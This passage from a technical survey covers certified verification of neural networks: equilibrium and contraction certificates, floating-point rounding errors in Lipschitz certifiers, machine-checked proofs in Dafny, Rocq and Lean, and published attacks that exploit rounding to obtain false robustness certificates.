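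*A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) points out that the test can fail even when x₀ is close to a true solution, if interval arithmetic makes the enclosures too wide. A smaller box narrows the enclosures, but shrinking it around a fixed centre can eventually exclude the solution, as Borisevich (2026) warns in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*. A certifier should therefore improve x₀ as it shrinks the box.

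### Folds

As u falls, the upper equilibrium of the tanh unit moves down and the middle one moves up. They merge at x = 1/√2 when u is about −0.533, and neither exists for lower u. A point where two equilibria merge and disappear is called a fold.

At the fold, the slope of tanh is 1 − x² = 1/2, so the slope of the update is 1. Strict contraction therefore fails in any norm on any region around this point, because a map that shrinks all distances by a factor q < 1 has a Jacobian with spectral radius at most q, and here that radius is 1. The Krawczyk and Newton–Kantorovich tests also fail, because I − DW is singular and no Y can make YJ invertible.

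A better test could not bound the sensitivity here, because the response d / (1 − 2d) grows without bound as d approaches 1/2. At the upper equilibrium, the response is 0.10 for u = 0, 1.57 for u = −0.51 and about 5.2 for u = −0.53. This equilibrium is at 0.738 when u = −0.53, but it disappears if u falls to −0.54, and the iteration then settles near −0.99.

### Following an equilibrium past a fold

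A certifier can follow one equilibrium as the input changes instead of testing isolated boxes. *Determination of stable branches of relative equilibria of the N-vortex problem* (2023) takes approximate solutions at two nearby parameter values, connects them with a line segment and applies a Newton–Kantorovich test that covers the whole segment. Joining such segments certifies a continuous branch of equilibria.

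Borisevich's single-author preprint from September 2026 proposes a similar method for equilibrium networks. For a path with no folds, the method assumes that ‖(I − DW)⁻¹‖ is at most K at every equilibrium in a chosen region, for every input on the path. It also assumes that the input changes F at a rate of at most B and that no equilibrium touches the region's boundary. Under these conditions, a given starting equilibrium continues uniquely and moves at a speed of at most KB, although other equilibria may exist elsewhere in the region.

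The method passes a fold by treating the input as another unknown and adding an equation that fixes the solution's position along the curve. For the tanh unit, x can measure this position because each x corresponds to exactly one input, u = atanh(x) − 2x. At the fold, the derivatives of F with respect to x and u are 0 and −1/2. Adding a row for the new equation gives the matrix with rows (0, −1/2) and (1, 0), whose inverse has norm 2. The enclosure test therefore works again, but it certifies the position of the curve, not a finite sensitivity of x to u.

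Borisevich uses this to follow the curve from x = −0.8 through both folds to the equilibrium with u = −0.51 and x between 0.75 and 0.8. The unit has three equilibria at that input, so a certificate has to specify which one it covers. Here the starting point and the direction along the curve determine which one.

The preprint claims that this can be done for larger networks in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of digits required. The claim depends on several assumptions:

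- The user supplies a certified starting equilibrium and a direction.
- The activations are smooth, with bounded second derivatives, which excludes ReLU.
- The branch has a known maximum length and stays away from points where the combined derivatives with respect to x and u lose full rank.
- A separate procedure recognises the desired endpoint.
- The constants in these bounds grow at most polynomially with the problem.

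The method does not derive these bounds from arbitrary weights, and it may need exponentially many boxes without the bounds. Borisevich reports that the proof checker Lean has verified the core of the argument, but this does not show that any particular network satisfies the assumptions. The executable example of crossing a fold uses the equation x² + u = 0. The example needs a computing budget of 21 units and correctly returns "inconclusive" with 20.

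### Contraction over a region

A successful enclosure test doesn't imply that a system settles at the equilibrium. For example, the Krawczyk test certifies the tanh unit's equilibrium near 0, although the iteration moves away from it. For a system that evolves continuously, such as a drone with a learned controller, a contraction certificate can show that nearby trajectories approach each other.

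Let the state x follow ẋ = f(x), where f includes the controller network, and let J(x) be the Jacobian of f. A small difference δ between two trajectories changes at the rate J(x)δ, so its squared length changes at the rate δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ. If J + Jᵀ + 2cI has no positive eigenvalues for some c > 0, the length of δ falls at least as fast as e^(−ct).

The system ẋ = −x + tanh(2x + u) has the same equilibria as the tanh unit. The derivative of its right-hand side with respect to x is −1 + 2d, where d is the slope of tanh at 2x + u. On [0.9, 1] with |u| ≤ 0.05, this derivative is at most −0.77, so the distance between two trajectories in the interval shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.77t). Trajectories cannot leave the interval, because x increases at 0.9 and decreases at 1. Near x = 0, the derivative is about 1 and trajectories separate.

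As in the previous section, measuring length differently can certify more systems. A contraction metric assigns each state x a symmetric matrix M(x) with positive eigenvalues, and the squared length of δ becomes δᵀM(x)δ. The condition is then that

A(x) = M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) + 2cM(x)

has no positive eigenvalues at any x in the region, where Ṁ(x) is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. M can itself be the output of a neural network. Writing it as ΘᵀΘ + aI, with a > 0 and a matrix Θ computed by the network, ensures that its eigenvalues are positive.

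### One matrix that dominates the family

The condition on A(x) is an infinite family of matrix inequalities, one for each state. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) replaces them with a single eigenvalue calculation. The method first uses interval arithmetic to enclose every entry of A(x) over a box of states, then builds a symmetric matrix G from these intervals. Each diagonal entry of G is the upper end of the corresponding interval, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value in its interval. G is therefore a Metzler matrix, meaning that none of its off-diagonal entries are negative.

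If the largest eigenvalue of G is at most 0, the condition holds for all states in the box. For any vector v, replacing v with its absolute values |v| and A(x) with G can only increase the sum, so

vᵀA(x)v ≤ |v|ᵀG|v| ≤ 0.

For example, let A(x) be a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries in [−3, −2] and off-diagonal entries in [−1, 0.5]. Then G has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) and largest eigenvalue −1, so the test succeeds.

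Dropping the signs of the off-diagonal entries can make the test fail on a matrix that satisfies the condition. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1 satisfies it, because its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0. But G then has −1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.

### Checking the corners of an interval matrix

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) keeps the signs of the matrix entries by checking corners of the interval matrix, which are matrices with every entry at one end of its interval. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix's symmetric part is a convex function of the matrix, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. An n × n interval matrix has 2^(n²) corners, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 10.

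A 1994 theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces this to 2ⁿ. Let C be the matrix of midpoints and R the matrix of half-widths. For any matrix A in the interval matrix and any vector v,

vᵀAv ≤ vᵀCv + |v|ᵀR|v|.

If S is the diagonal matrix of the signs of v, then |v| = Sv, and the right-hand side equals vᵀ(C + SRS)v. So it is enough to check C + SRS for every S with diagonal entries 1 and −1, which gives 1,024 choices of S for n = 10. Each C + SRS belongs to the interval matrix, so the resulting maximum is exact.

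The corner check can succeed when the Metzler test fails, as it does for a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix with diagonal entries in [−1.25, −1.15] and off-diagonal entries in [−1.05, −0.95]. The largest eigenvalue of every corner is below −0.05, but the matrix G, which has −1.15 on the diagonal and 1.05 elsewhere, has a largest eigenvalue of 0.95. The Metzler test is still useful in high dimensions because it needs only one eigenvalue calculation, while the corner check would need about a billion for 30 state variables.

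Even an exact corner check depends on how tight the enclosure of A(x) is. With one state variable and M = Θ², the condition can be written as the sum

Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ²

or as the product 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)), which has the same value. Harapanahalli and colleagues compare the two for Θ in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5], J in [−1, 1] and c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic encloses the sum in [−5.75, 1.5], which is inconclusive, and the product in [−5, 0], which proves the condition. They therefore enclose a matrix version of the product. It is not symmetric, but its symmetric part is half of A(x).

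### Partitioning the region

If a test fails on a box, the certifier can split the box, as with Jacobian enclosures, and then split further only the pieces that still fail. As the pieces shrink, the enclosure approaches the exact value of A(x) at each state.

The corner check then eventually succeeds if all the eigenvalues of A(x) are below some negative number throughout the region. The Metzler test may still fail, because even at a single state it replaces the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. It fails for the 3 × 3 matrix with every entry equal to −1, however finely the region is split.

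Another approach evaluates the condition on a grid of states. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) computes a Lipschitz constant L for the largest eigenvalue of A(x). If every state is within distance τ of a grid point, the certifier accepts only if this eigenvalue is at most −Lτ at every grid point. A rejection doesn't disprove contraction, since the true margin may be smaller than Lτ.

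The number of grid points grows quickly with the dimension. For a region that extends from −1 to 1 in every coordinate, with L = 10 and a true margin of 0.1, Preciado's formula gives 143 points per axis in two dimensions, about 20,000 in total. In ten dimensions it gives 318 per axis, about 10²⁵ in total. Box enclosures can avoid this growth when only a few coordinates need splitting.

### Experiments with learned controllers

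Davydov, Harapanahalli and colleagues train a controller and a contraction metric together, with the certificate in the training loss. They start with a small region. Each time the loss reaches zero, every box has passed the test, and they enlarge the region. The table gives the main results.

| | Davydov | Harapanahalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | inverted pendulum | quadrotor drone |
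| State dimension | 2 | 10 |
| Matrix test | Metzler matrix | 1,024 corners |
| Boxes | 256 at the start | 100 |
| Training | 20,000 epochs | 10,479 steps in 644 seconds |
| Certified region | angle ±160°, angular velocity ±5.33 | position ±10 and velocity ±5 on each axis, roll and pitch ±22.5°, yaw ±90°, thrust within a third of gravity |

The quadrotor needed only 100 boxes because Harapanahalli and colleagues split just two of the ten coordinates, roll and pitch, into ten parts each. They trained on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, and the controller and the metric were networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For the pendulum, Davydov sets c = 0 in the derivation, so the condition proves only that distances do not grow. Proving that they shrink requires a positive c.

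The quadrotor certificate has c = 0.1, and the eigenvalues of M lie between 1 and 50. The Euclidean length of a small difference may therefore first grow by a factor of up to √50, or about 7.1. The bound takes about 20 seconds to fall below the initial difference.

The guarantee also applies only while trajectories stay in the certified region, and neither experiment includes a proof that they do. In the quadrotor simulations, some trajectories left the region and then returned, which the certificate doesn't cover. Preciado adds that to bound the distance between two trajectories, every point on a path connecting their starting states must stay in the region as it moves with the system, not just the two endpoints. This is because the proof adds up the small differences along that path.

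Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for tracking a planned trajectory. If all states within Euclidean distance r of the plan lie inside the region, the guarantee covers starting errors up to r/√50. For a hovering quadrotor, the roll and pitch limits restrict r to 0.39, so the guarantee covers starting errors up to about 0.056. If the error is entirely in position and the units are metres, that is less than 6 centimetres, although the certified region extends 10 metres in each direction. A calculation using distances in the learned metric could cover more starting states, but those distances are hard to compute.

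A learned metric is not always necessary. Preciado found that a constant matrix M was enough to certify a polynomial test system and the smallest region of a physical swing model. For the swing model, Preciado also used sets of states with bounded energy. Trajectories cannot leave these sets, so the guarantees on those sets extend to whole trajectories.

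## Rounding and proof checking in the certifier itself

The bounds in the earlier sections are inequalities between real numbers, but a certifier usually computes them with numbers of limited precision. A float64 number has 53 significant binary digits, about 16 in decimal, and the processor rounds the result of each operation to a nearby number of that length. The largest relative error of one rounding is the unit roundoff u, which is 2⁻⁵³ for float64 and 2⁻²⁴ for float32. This limit doesn't hold for results very close to zero, which the computer may replace with 0.

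### A Lipschitz bound of zero

Tobler and colleagues built a network with one input x and two outputs, wx and −wx, where w is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive float32 number stored at full precision. The margin between the outputs changes at the rate 2w, so its Lipschitz constant is about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸. Leino's unverified certifier returned 0 for this constant, then certified every output at every radius, although the predicted class changes at x = 0. The square of such a weight is about 10⁻⁷⁶, far below the smallest positive float32 number, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a norm computed by squaring the entries in float32 comes out as 0.

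The verified certifier gives 7.2761 × 10⁻¹² for the same network. This bound is valid but about 3 × 10²⁶ times too large. For inputs of ordinary size, the network's margins are around 10⁻³⁸, so the certifier accepts almost nothing.

Trained networks rarely have such weights, but an attacker can produce them. Halving all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without biases and doubling those in the next leaves the network's function unchanged. The attacker can repeat this until the first layer's weights are small enough for the attack.

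### Overstated radii

Rounding can also make a certified radius too large when the weights have ordinary sizes. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, studied this first for linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If the computed radius exceeds R, the certificate covers a thin shell of inputs that the classifier may assign to the other class. Jin and colleagues searched this shell by trying many floating-point numbers near the point where the shortest path meets the boundary. In float64, the computed radius was too large in about half of their random trials, as expected if rounding goes up as often as down.

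Jin and colleagues found counterexamples for about 50 per cent of random linear classifiers when they computed the length of the perturbation in floating point. The rate was about 5 per cent when they required a proven upper bound on that length to lie within the certified radius. They also ran the classifier in floating point, so its rounding may have contributed to these failures. Published neural network verifiers also accepted radii at which the attack had already found an adversarial image, although for this test they used only the rounded length.

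Subtracting a small constant from each radius doesn't fix these errors in general. They are often as small as 10⁻¹⁵, but their size depends on the data and the model. Multiplying x and b by 2⁵⁰ changes only the exponents of the numbers in the calculation, so the radius and its error both grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and an error of 10⁻¹⁵ becomes about 1. Jin and colleagues constructed a classifier with errors of up to about 1,000 and report that one can still attack a radius after subtracting 0.1 from it.

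Reducing the radius by a fixed percentage fails as well, because large terms can cancel. Let w = (1, 1, 1), b = 0 and x = (10¹⁶, 1.25, −10¹⁶). The true sum is 1.25 and the true radius is 0.72. Neighbouring float64 numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1.25 rounds to 10¹⁶ + 2. Subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves 2, and the computed radius is 1.15, which is 60 per cent too large. A sound correction has to track the rounding errors through the calculation of the radius.

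### Outward-rounded intervals

Interval arithmetic, which the earlier sections used for ranges of inputs, can also account for rounding errors if it rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. For example, 1/3 becomes the interval between the two floating-point numbers on either side of it. Processors that follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, can round in either direction on request.

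In the example with three features, 10¹⁶ + 1.25 becomes the interval [10¹⁶, 10¹⁶ + 2]. Subtracting 10¹⁶ gives [0, 2], and dividing by an enclosure of √3 gives a radius between 0 and about 1.155. The certifier returns the lower end, 0, which is sound but useless here. Improving it requires more digits. With 60 binary digits instead of 53, the sum is exact and the lower end is 0.72. Zhou and colleagues use arbitrary-precision intervals of this kind, and point out that the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis is valid in theory but runs in ordinary floating point.

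Jin and colleagues prove that this remedy works for any certification formula. If each operation in the formula receives intervals that contain the true values and returns an interval that contains the true result, then by induction the final interval contains the true radius, so its lower end is safe to certify. When they computed the radii of the random linear classifiers this way, their attack no longer succeeded on any of them. A margin check works the same way, but needs the upper end of the interval for the Lipschitz constant and the lower end of the interval for the margin.

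The remedy depends on the interval library being correct. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) presents a software library in the proof assistant Lean and proves that its directed addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root give outward enclosures. If a result is too large for the format, infinity can be a valid upper end of the interval.

### Exact fractions

Another remedy is to avoid rounding. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, and sums, products and quotients of fractions are also fractions, so a program can compute them exactly. But multiplying two numbers roughly doubles the number of digits, so the fractions quickly become long. Tobler and colleagues truncate the entries in Gram iteration, the method from the section on weights. Without truncation, twelve steps would turn 24-bit weights into entries of about 100,000 bits.

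Square roots are usually not fractions, so the certifier needs a fraction that is provably no smaller. Tobler and colleagues use Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x with

(r + x/r) / 2.

Each new estimate is the average of r and x/r. The average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product, which here is x, so every new estimate is at least √x. For x = 2 and a first estimate of 2, the method gives 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408. The last is about 1.414216, slightly above √2 ≈ 1.414214.

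The bound of 7.2761 × 10⁻¹² is loose because the program stops when a step changes the estimate by at most 10⁻¹¹. For the network with tiny weights, x is almost zero, so each step halves the estimate, starting from 1. After 37 steps the estimate is 2⁻³⁷, or about 7.276 × 10⁻¹², and the last change is below 10⁻¹¹, so the program stops.

Even with truncated fractions, the norms of the CIFAR-10 network, whose first weight matrix has 512 rows and 3,072 columns, took 19 hours.

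### Gram iteration in float64

Murray keeps Gram iteration but runs the matrix product, its most compute-intensive step, in float64. Simpler bounds that need no iteration, such as the Frobenius norm, were 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer of his networks. The product of these bounds over all layers would have been 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large.

One step starts from a float64 matrix A with p rows and proceeds as follows.

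1. Compute N, the float64 version of AᵀA, and a bound ξ on the norm of the error N − AᵀA.
2. Divide N by c, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, so that the numbers stay near 1.
3. Round the result to a float64 matrix B and compute a bound t on this rounding error.

The next step uses B in place of A. Since ‖A‖² = ‖AᵀA‖, the norms satisfy

‖A‖² ≤ ‖N‖ + ξ ≤ c(‖B‖ + t) + ξ = c(‖B‖ + δ), where δ = t + ξ/c.

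After the last step, the program computes an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the final matrix. It then works backwards through the steps. For each one, it adds δ, multiplies by c and computes an upper bound on the square root. The result is an upper bound on the norm of the original matrix.

The bound ξ comes from counting roundings. Each entry of AᵀA is a sum of p products, and at most p roundings affect each product. The entry's error is therefore at most

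γ = (1 + u)ᵖ − 1

times the sum of the absolute values of the products, which is at most the product of the lengths of two columns of A. Combining all the entries gives ξ = γ‖A‖_F², plus a minute term for results close to zero. For p = 3,072, γ is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³.

Leaving out the error terms can give a bound below the true norm. For example, the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), from the section on weights, has norm 1.6180. Suppose we compute the products exactly but round the entries to two decimals after each division. The first product has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) and Frobenius norm 2.646, so we can take c = 2.65. Dividing and rounding gives rows (0.38, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.75), with a rounding error of at most 0.0066. A second step with c = 0.98 gives rows (0.29, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.72), with an error of at most 0.0056. Working backwards gives 1.6176 without the error terms and 1.625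 with them.

Murray computes the bounds c, t and ξ mostly in exact fractions. This takes little time, because the time for bookkeeping grows with the number of entries, while the time for the matrix product grows with the cube of the width. He computes Frobenius norms as float64 sums and then enlarges them to allow for rounding. If a float64 result overflows, or a sum is too long for the error formula, the program does not issue a certificate.

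Computing all the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, compared with what Murray describes as tens of hours in exact arithmetic. On the three image networks, the two methods agree to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per layer. Over eight layers this could change the product by less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the tracked errors have almost no effect on the bound.

Some of the speed comes from algebra rather than float64. Since M and Mᵀ have the same norm, the iteration can use MMᵀ when it is smaller than MᵀM. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, this replaces a 3,072-row matrix with a 512-row one, which reduced the time from minutes to seconds.

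### Turning a solver's answer into a proof

Semidefinite solvers round too, and their answers are often slightly invalid. With its signs reversed, LipSDP's condition for one hidden layer is that the matrix

P = [ ρI , −W₁ᵀT ; −TW₁ , 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

has no negative eigenvalues. At the smallest possible ρ, the smallest eigenvalue of P is exactly zero. A tiny error in the solver can therefore make it negative, and √ρ may then be below the true Lipschitz constant.

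The one-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) has Lipschitz constant 1, and the best solution is ρ = 1 and T = 1. If the solver returns ρ = 0.999 and T = 1.001, the matrix P has rows (0.999, −1.001) and (−1.001, 1.002), and its smallest eigenvalue is about −0.0005. The resulting bound, √0.999, is false because it is below the true constant.

A small shift repairs the solution. Add a number e to every diagonal entry of T and e(1 + ‖W₁‖²) to ρ. For a vector with parts a and b, this increases the quadratic form of P by

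e · ((1 + ‖W₁‖²)‖a‖² − 2bᵀW₁a + 2‖b‖²) ≥ e · (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²).

The inequality holds because (‖W₁‖ · ‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² is never negative. The shift therefore raises every eigenvalue of P by at least e. In the example, e = 0.0006 is enough. It gives T = 1.0016 and ρ = 1.0002, so P has rows (1.0002, −1.0016) and (−1.0016, 1.0032). Both diagonal entries are positive and the determinant is about 0.0002, also positive, which proves that both eigenvalues are positive. The certified constant is √1.0002, or about 1.0001.

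With more hidden layers, the multipliers of the earlier layers need larger shifts, because they also have to outweigh the blocks that connect them to the next layer.

For a large matrix, the certifier can't rely on computed eigenvalues to prove positivity, since they also contain rounding errors. It can use them to choose e and then check the shifted matrix P in a separate calculation. It picks a small number μ > 0 and computes a matrix R for which RᵀR is close to P − μI. The standard method for this is Cholesky factorisation, which finds a triangular R. The difference E = P − μI − RᵀR is not zero, because of rounding, but for every vector v

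vᵀPv = ‖Rv‖² + μ‖v‖² + vᵀEv ≥ (μ − ‖E‖) · ‖v‖².

The certifier encloses the entries of E with outward-rounded intervals and bounds ‖E‖ by the Frobenius norm. If this bound is below μ, P is positive definite. A poor R can only make the test fail. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the solver, the eigenvalue routine or the factorisation, and only the final matrix calculation has to be rigorous. The certifier must carry out this calculation on the same weights it certifies, and confirm that every entry of T is nonnegative.

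### Errors that careful rounding does not prevent

Tobler and colleagues found two further errors in Leino's certifier, both unrelated to rounding. To avoid division by zero in power iteration, the program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one iteration shrinks the vector to 10⁻¹⁰ of its length, so the added constant dominates. The program estimated the layer's norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, below the true value of 10⁻⁵.

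Tobler and colleagues made this error much larger by repeatedly halving one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubling the next. The certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples at that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

The other error was in the margin check. The program should have excluded only the predicted class from the comparison, but it excluded every class whose output equalled the top output. When all outputs were equal, no classes remained to compare, so the program certified the input at any radius.

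Interval arithmetic would not have corrected either faulty procedure, because it only controls rounding error. A proof assistant can exclude such errors. The user writes the definitions, the claim that the procedure meets its specification, and the proof, and the software rejects any step that doesn't follow. The result still depends on the definitions, on any axioms (statements accepted without proof), and on trusted code, meaning code in which an undetected error could produce a false certificate.

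### Dafny, Rocq and Lean

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against its specification. They proved that the square-root routine and Gram iteration never return too small a number, and that the program combines the norms into valid margin constants. They also proved that if the final check accepts an output, every network and input that produce this output are robust at the given radius, provided the margin constants are valid for them. These proofs apply to networks without biases that run in exact arithmetic.

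The proofs assume three axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the identity ‖MᵀM‖ = ‖M‖², and the fact that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Users must also trust Dafny's verifier and compiler, the library for fractions, and the code that reads the weights and outputs.

Murray proved his theory in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The proofs cover the error of the float64 matrix product and all of Gram iteration, for every run that passes the program's own checks. He assumed the spectral norm rather than constructing it in Rocq, using one axiom for the function and nine for its standard properties. The actual spectral norm has all nine properties, so these axioms do not contradict each other. The proofs also use up to six axioms from Rocq's standard library, and a Rocq command lists the axioms each theorem depends on.

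The program that certifies networks is separate from these proofs. It is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python and uses external software for fractions and matrix products. On the three image networks, the part that works in exact arithmetic produces outputs identical to those of the Dafny certifier. For the floating-point part, Murray relies on an audit. The error bound for a sum of products holds for any order of addition, but the Rocq proof covers only adding the products one after another, whereas fast matrix libraries often group them differently.

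Murray used generative AI to help develop the proofs and the Python program. Rocq checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it, so he could concentrate on auditing the definitions, axioms and theorem statements, but the Python code has no such check.

TorchLean, built in Lean by George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), separates producing a certificate from checking it. An external verifier, such as one from the CROWN family, can use any method to search for bounds. It then passes them to Lean, which checks them against a formal definition of the network as a graph of operations. An error in the external verifier can lead to a rejected certificate, but a correct checker will not accept a false one. Similarly, in the semidefinite example, the solver produces the certificate and the positivity test checks it.

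George and colleagues also prove that automatic differentiation computes the correct derivative for any well-formed graph, provided each operation satisfies a local correctness condition. TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors, but it treats the graphics processor code as an external interface, not verified code.

The following table compares the three developments.

| | Proved | Assumed | Trusted or unverified code |
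|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues, Dafny | the certifier's code, from matrix norms to the margin check | three facts of linear algebra | Dafny's verifier and compiler, fraction library, input and output |
| Murray, Rocq | the mathematical theory, including float64 Gram iteration | ten axioms about the spectral norm and up to six from the standard library | Rocq's proof checker, the Python certifier and its libraries |
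| George and colleagues, Lean | differentiation for supported graphs; Lean also checks external certificates | local correctness conditions for the operations | Lean's proof checker and external runtimes such as graphics-processor code; external verifiers need no trust when Lean checks their output |

### A general lemma and a bound on one network

A lemma shows that Gram iteration never returns too small a number for any matrix. To get the number for a particular network, someone has to run the procedure on its trained weights, and the reliability of that number depends on how they run it.

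For the matrix M from the rounding example, one step of Gram iteration gives the fourth root of 7 as an upper bound on ‖M‖. The specific claim ‖M‖ ≤ 1.627 therefore needs both the lemma and the calculation that 1.627⁴ is at least 7. A proof assistant can check this calculation as well, which makes the claim a theorem. The corresponding calculation for the CIFAR-10 network is much longer because the network has about 1.8 million weights.

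Murray proves the general lemma in Rocq, but his Python program calculates the constants for each network, so the constants are not Rocq theorems. An error in the Python code could make one of them wrong without contradicting any of the proofs. In Dafny, the verified code calculates the constants, so the proofs cover that calculation too. But the result is still the output of a compiled program, not a separate proof about the network.

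A checker such as TorchLean's can prove more, because what it checks includes the weights and the claimed bound. If Lean's proof checker does the whole calculation, the result is a theorem about that network as Lean defines it. Running the checker as compiled code is faster, but then the compiler must also be trusted. *FloatLib* cites experiments in which faster arithmetic also shortened the checking time for CoqInterval and ValidSDP, two tools that use floating-point bounds inside machine-checked proofs.

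George and colleagues warn that converting a model between software formats can change details such as how a layer pads the edges of an image. Even a proof about specific weights can then be correct for the converted model but fail to cover the model in use, which computes a different function.

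## Rounding in the network being certified

Even a perfectly computed Lipschitz constant describes a network that runs in exact real arithmetic. The deployed network usually runs in float32 and rounds after almost every operation. Its deviation is the distance between what it computes and what it would compute in exact arithmetic, and a certificate for the deployed network has to allow for this deviation.

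### Why the computed function jumps

A neuron that adds a bias of 1 to its input x in float32 can be far more sensitive than the exact function x + 1, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Neighbouring float32 numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, so for x = 2⁻²⁴ the exact sum lies halfway between 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³, and it rounds to 1. The next float32 input is only 2⁻⁴⁷ larger, but its sum rounds to 1 + 2⁻²³. The output therefore changes by 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input.

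More operations can increase the ratio. If the neuron adds 2⁻²⁴ before it adds 1, the same jump occurs at x = 2⁻⁴⁸, where float32 numbers are 2⁻⁷¹ apart, so the ratio is 2⁴⁸. A float32 network has finitely many possible inputs, so it has a Lipschitz constant, but it is too large to be useful. With L = 2²⁴, a margin of 1.2 would certify a radius of about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

The effect also appears in trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel of an image by up to 10⁻⁶ and found that the outputs fluctuated erratically. No ReLU neuron switched on or off, so the fluctuations came from rounding.

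### False certificates from complete verifiers

Jumps of this size matter most for complete verifiers, which certify every robust input, including some whose margin falls almost to zero within the permitted region. Jia and Rinard exploited this in MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. They darkened an image until lowering its brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would have lost the certificate. They then used the verifier to find a permitted image with a margin close to zero, and tried tiny random changes to that image until rounding changed the network's classification.

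They did this for five implementations of convolution (the main operation in image networks) on ordinary processors and graphics processors. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needed its own search. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the weights and architecture can make CROWN, an incomplete verifier, give wrong results.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, constructed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Murray describes these networks as backdoored, meaning that a trigger input changes their behaviour but the verifier still reports them as robust. Jin and colleagues point out that both attacks needed specially prepared inputs or networks, while their own attack on computed radii, described in the previous section, worked on unmodified ones.

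### Counterexamples to Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certifier usually overestimates how far the margin can fall, and the overestimate might be large enough to cover the rounding error. Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier, which computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

He first searched for any counterexample, starting from a test image and moving along a line that crosses the decision boundary. He stopped after finding 30 for each of the three image networks. These counterexamples exist only at tiny radii, which depend on the number format.

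| Format | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

He then searched at the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. This time the certified image had to be an original test image, and both images had to have ordinary 8-bit pixel values. He found no counterexamples on the naturally trained float32 networks.

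The two results are consistent. A certificate can be false only if the rounding errors in the two computed margins together exceed the amount by which the input passed the check plus the amount by which Lε overestimates the true fall in the margin. Both amounts can be tiny at a radius of 10⁻⁷, but at 0.3 they are usually far larger than the rounding errors of a naturally trained network.

But the real-arithmetic check does not measure the size of those errors, and an attacker who controls the weights can make them large. Murray altered the three networks so that very large intermediate values cancel before the output. The rounding error those values caused remains, as in the sum with 10¹⁶ in the previous section, and in these networks it was about a million times as large as before.

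The alteration left the Lipschitz constants unchanged and the margins almost unchanged. Accuracy on the test images fell from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent for the MNIST network and by less than two percentage points for the other two. The real-arithmetic certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST images. At the standard radii, the search refuted 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25 per cent of the certified images), 204 on Fashion-MNIST (2.5 per cent) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent). The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

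Increasing L would not account for the rounding error, because Lε vanishes as ε approaches zero and the rounding error does not. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds this error over the whole ball of inputs.

### How the deviation grows through the layers

The rounding model describes each computed operation as the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, plus an absolute error η:

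computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u.

Here ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The term η is needed only for multiplications and divisions with results very close to zero, and in float32 it is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

A neuron with n inputs adds up n products. As in the error bound for Gram iteration, the relative errors combine into the factor

γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

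which multiplies the sum of the absolute values of the products. For 784 inputs, γ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in float32 and 0.47 in float16.

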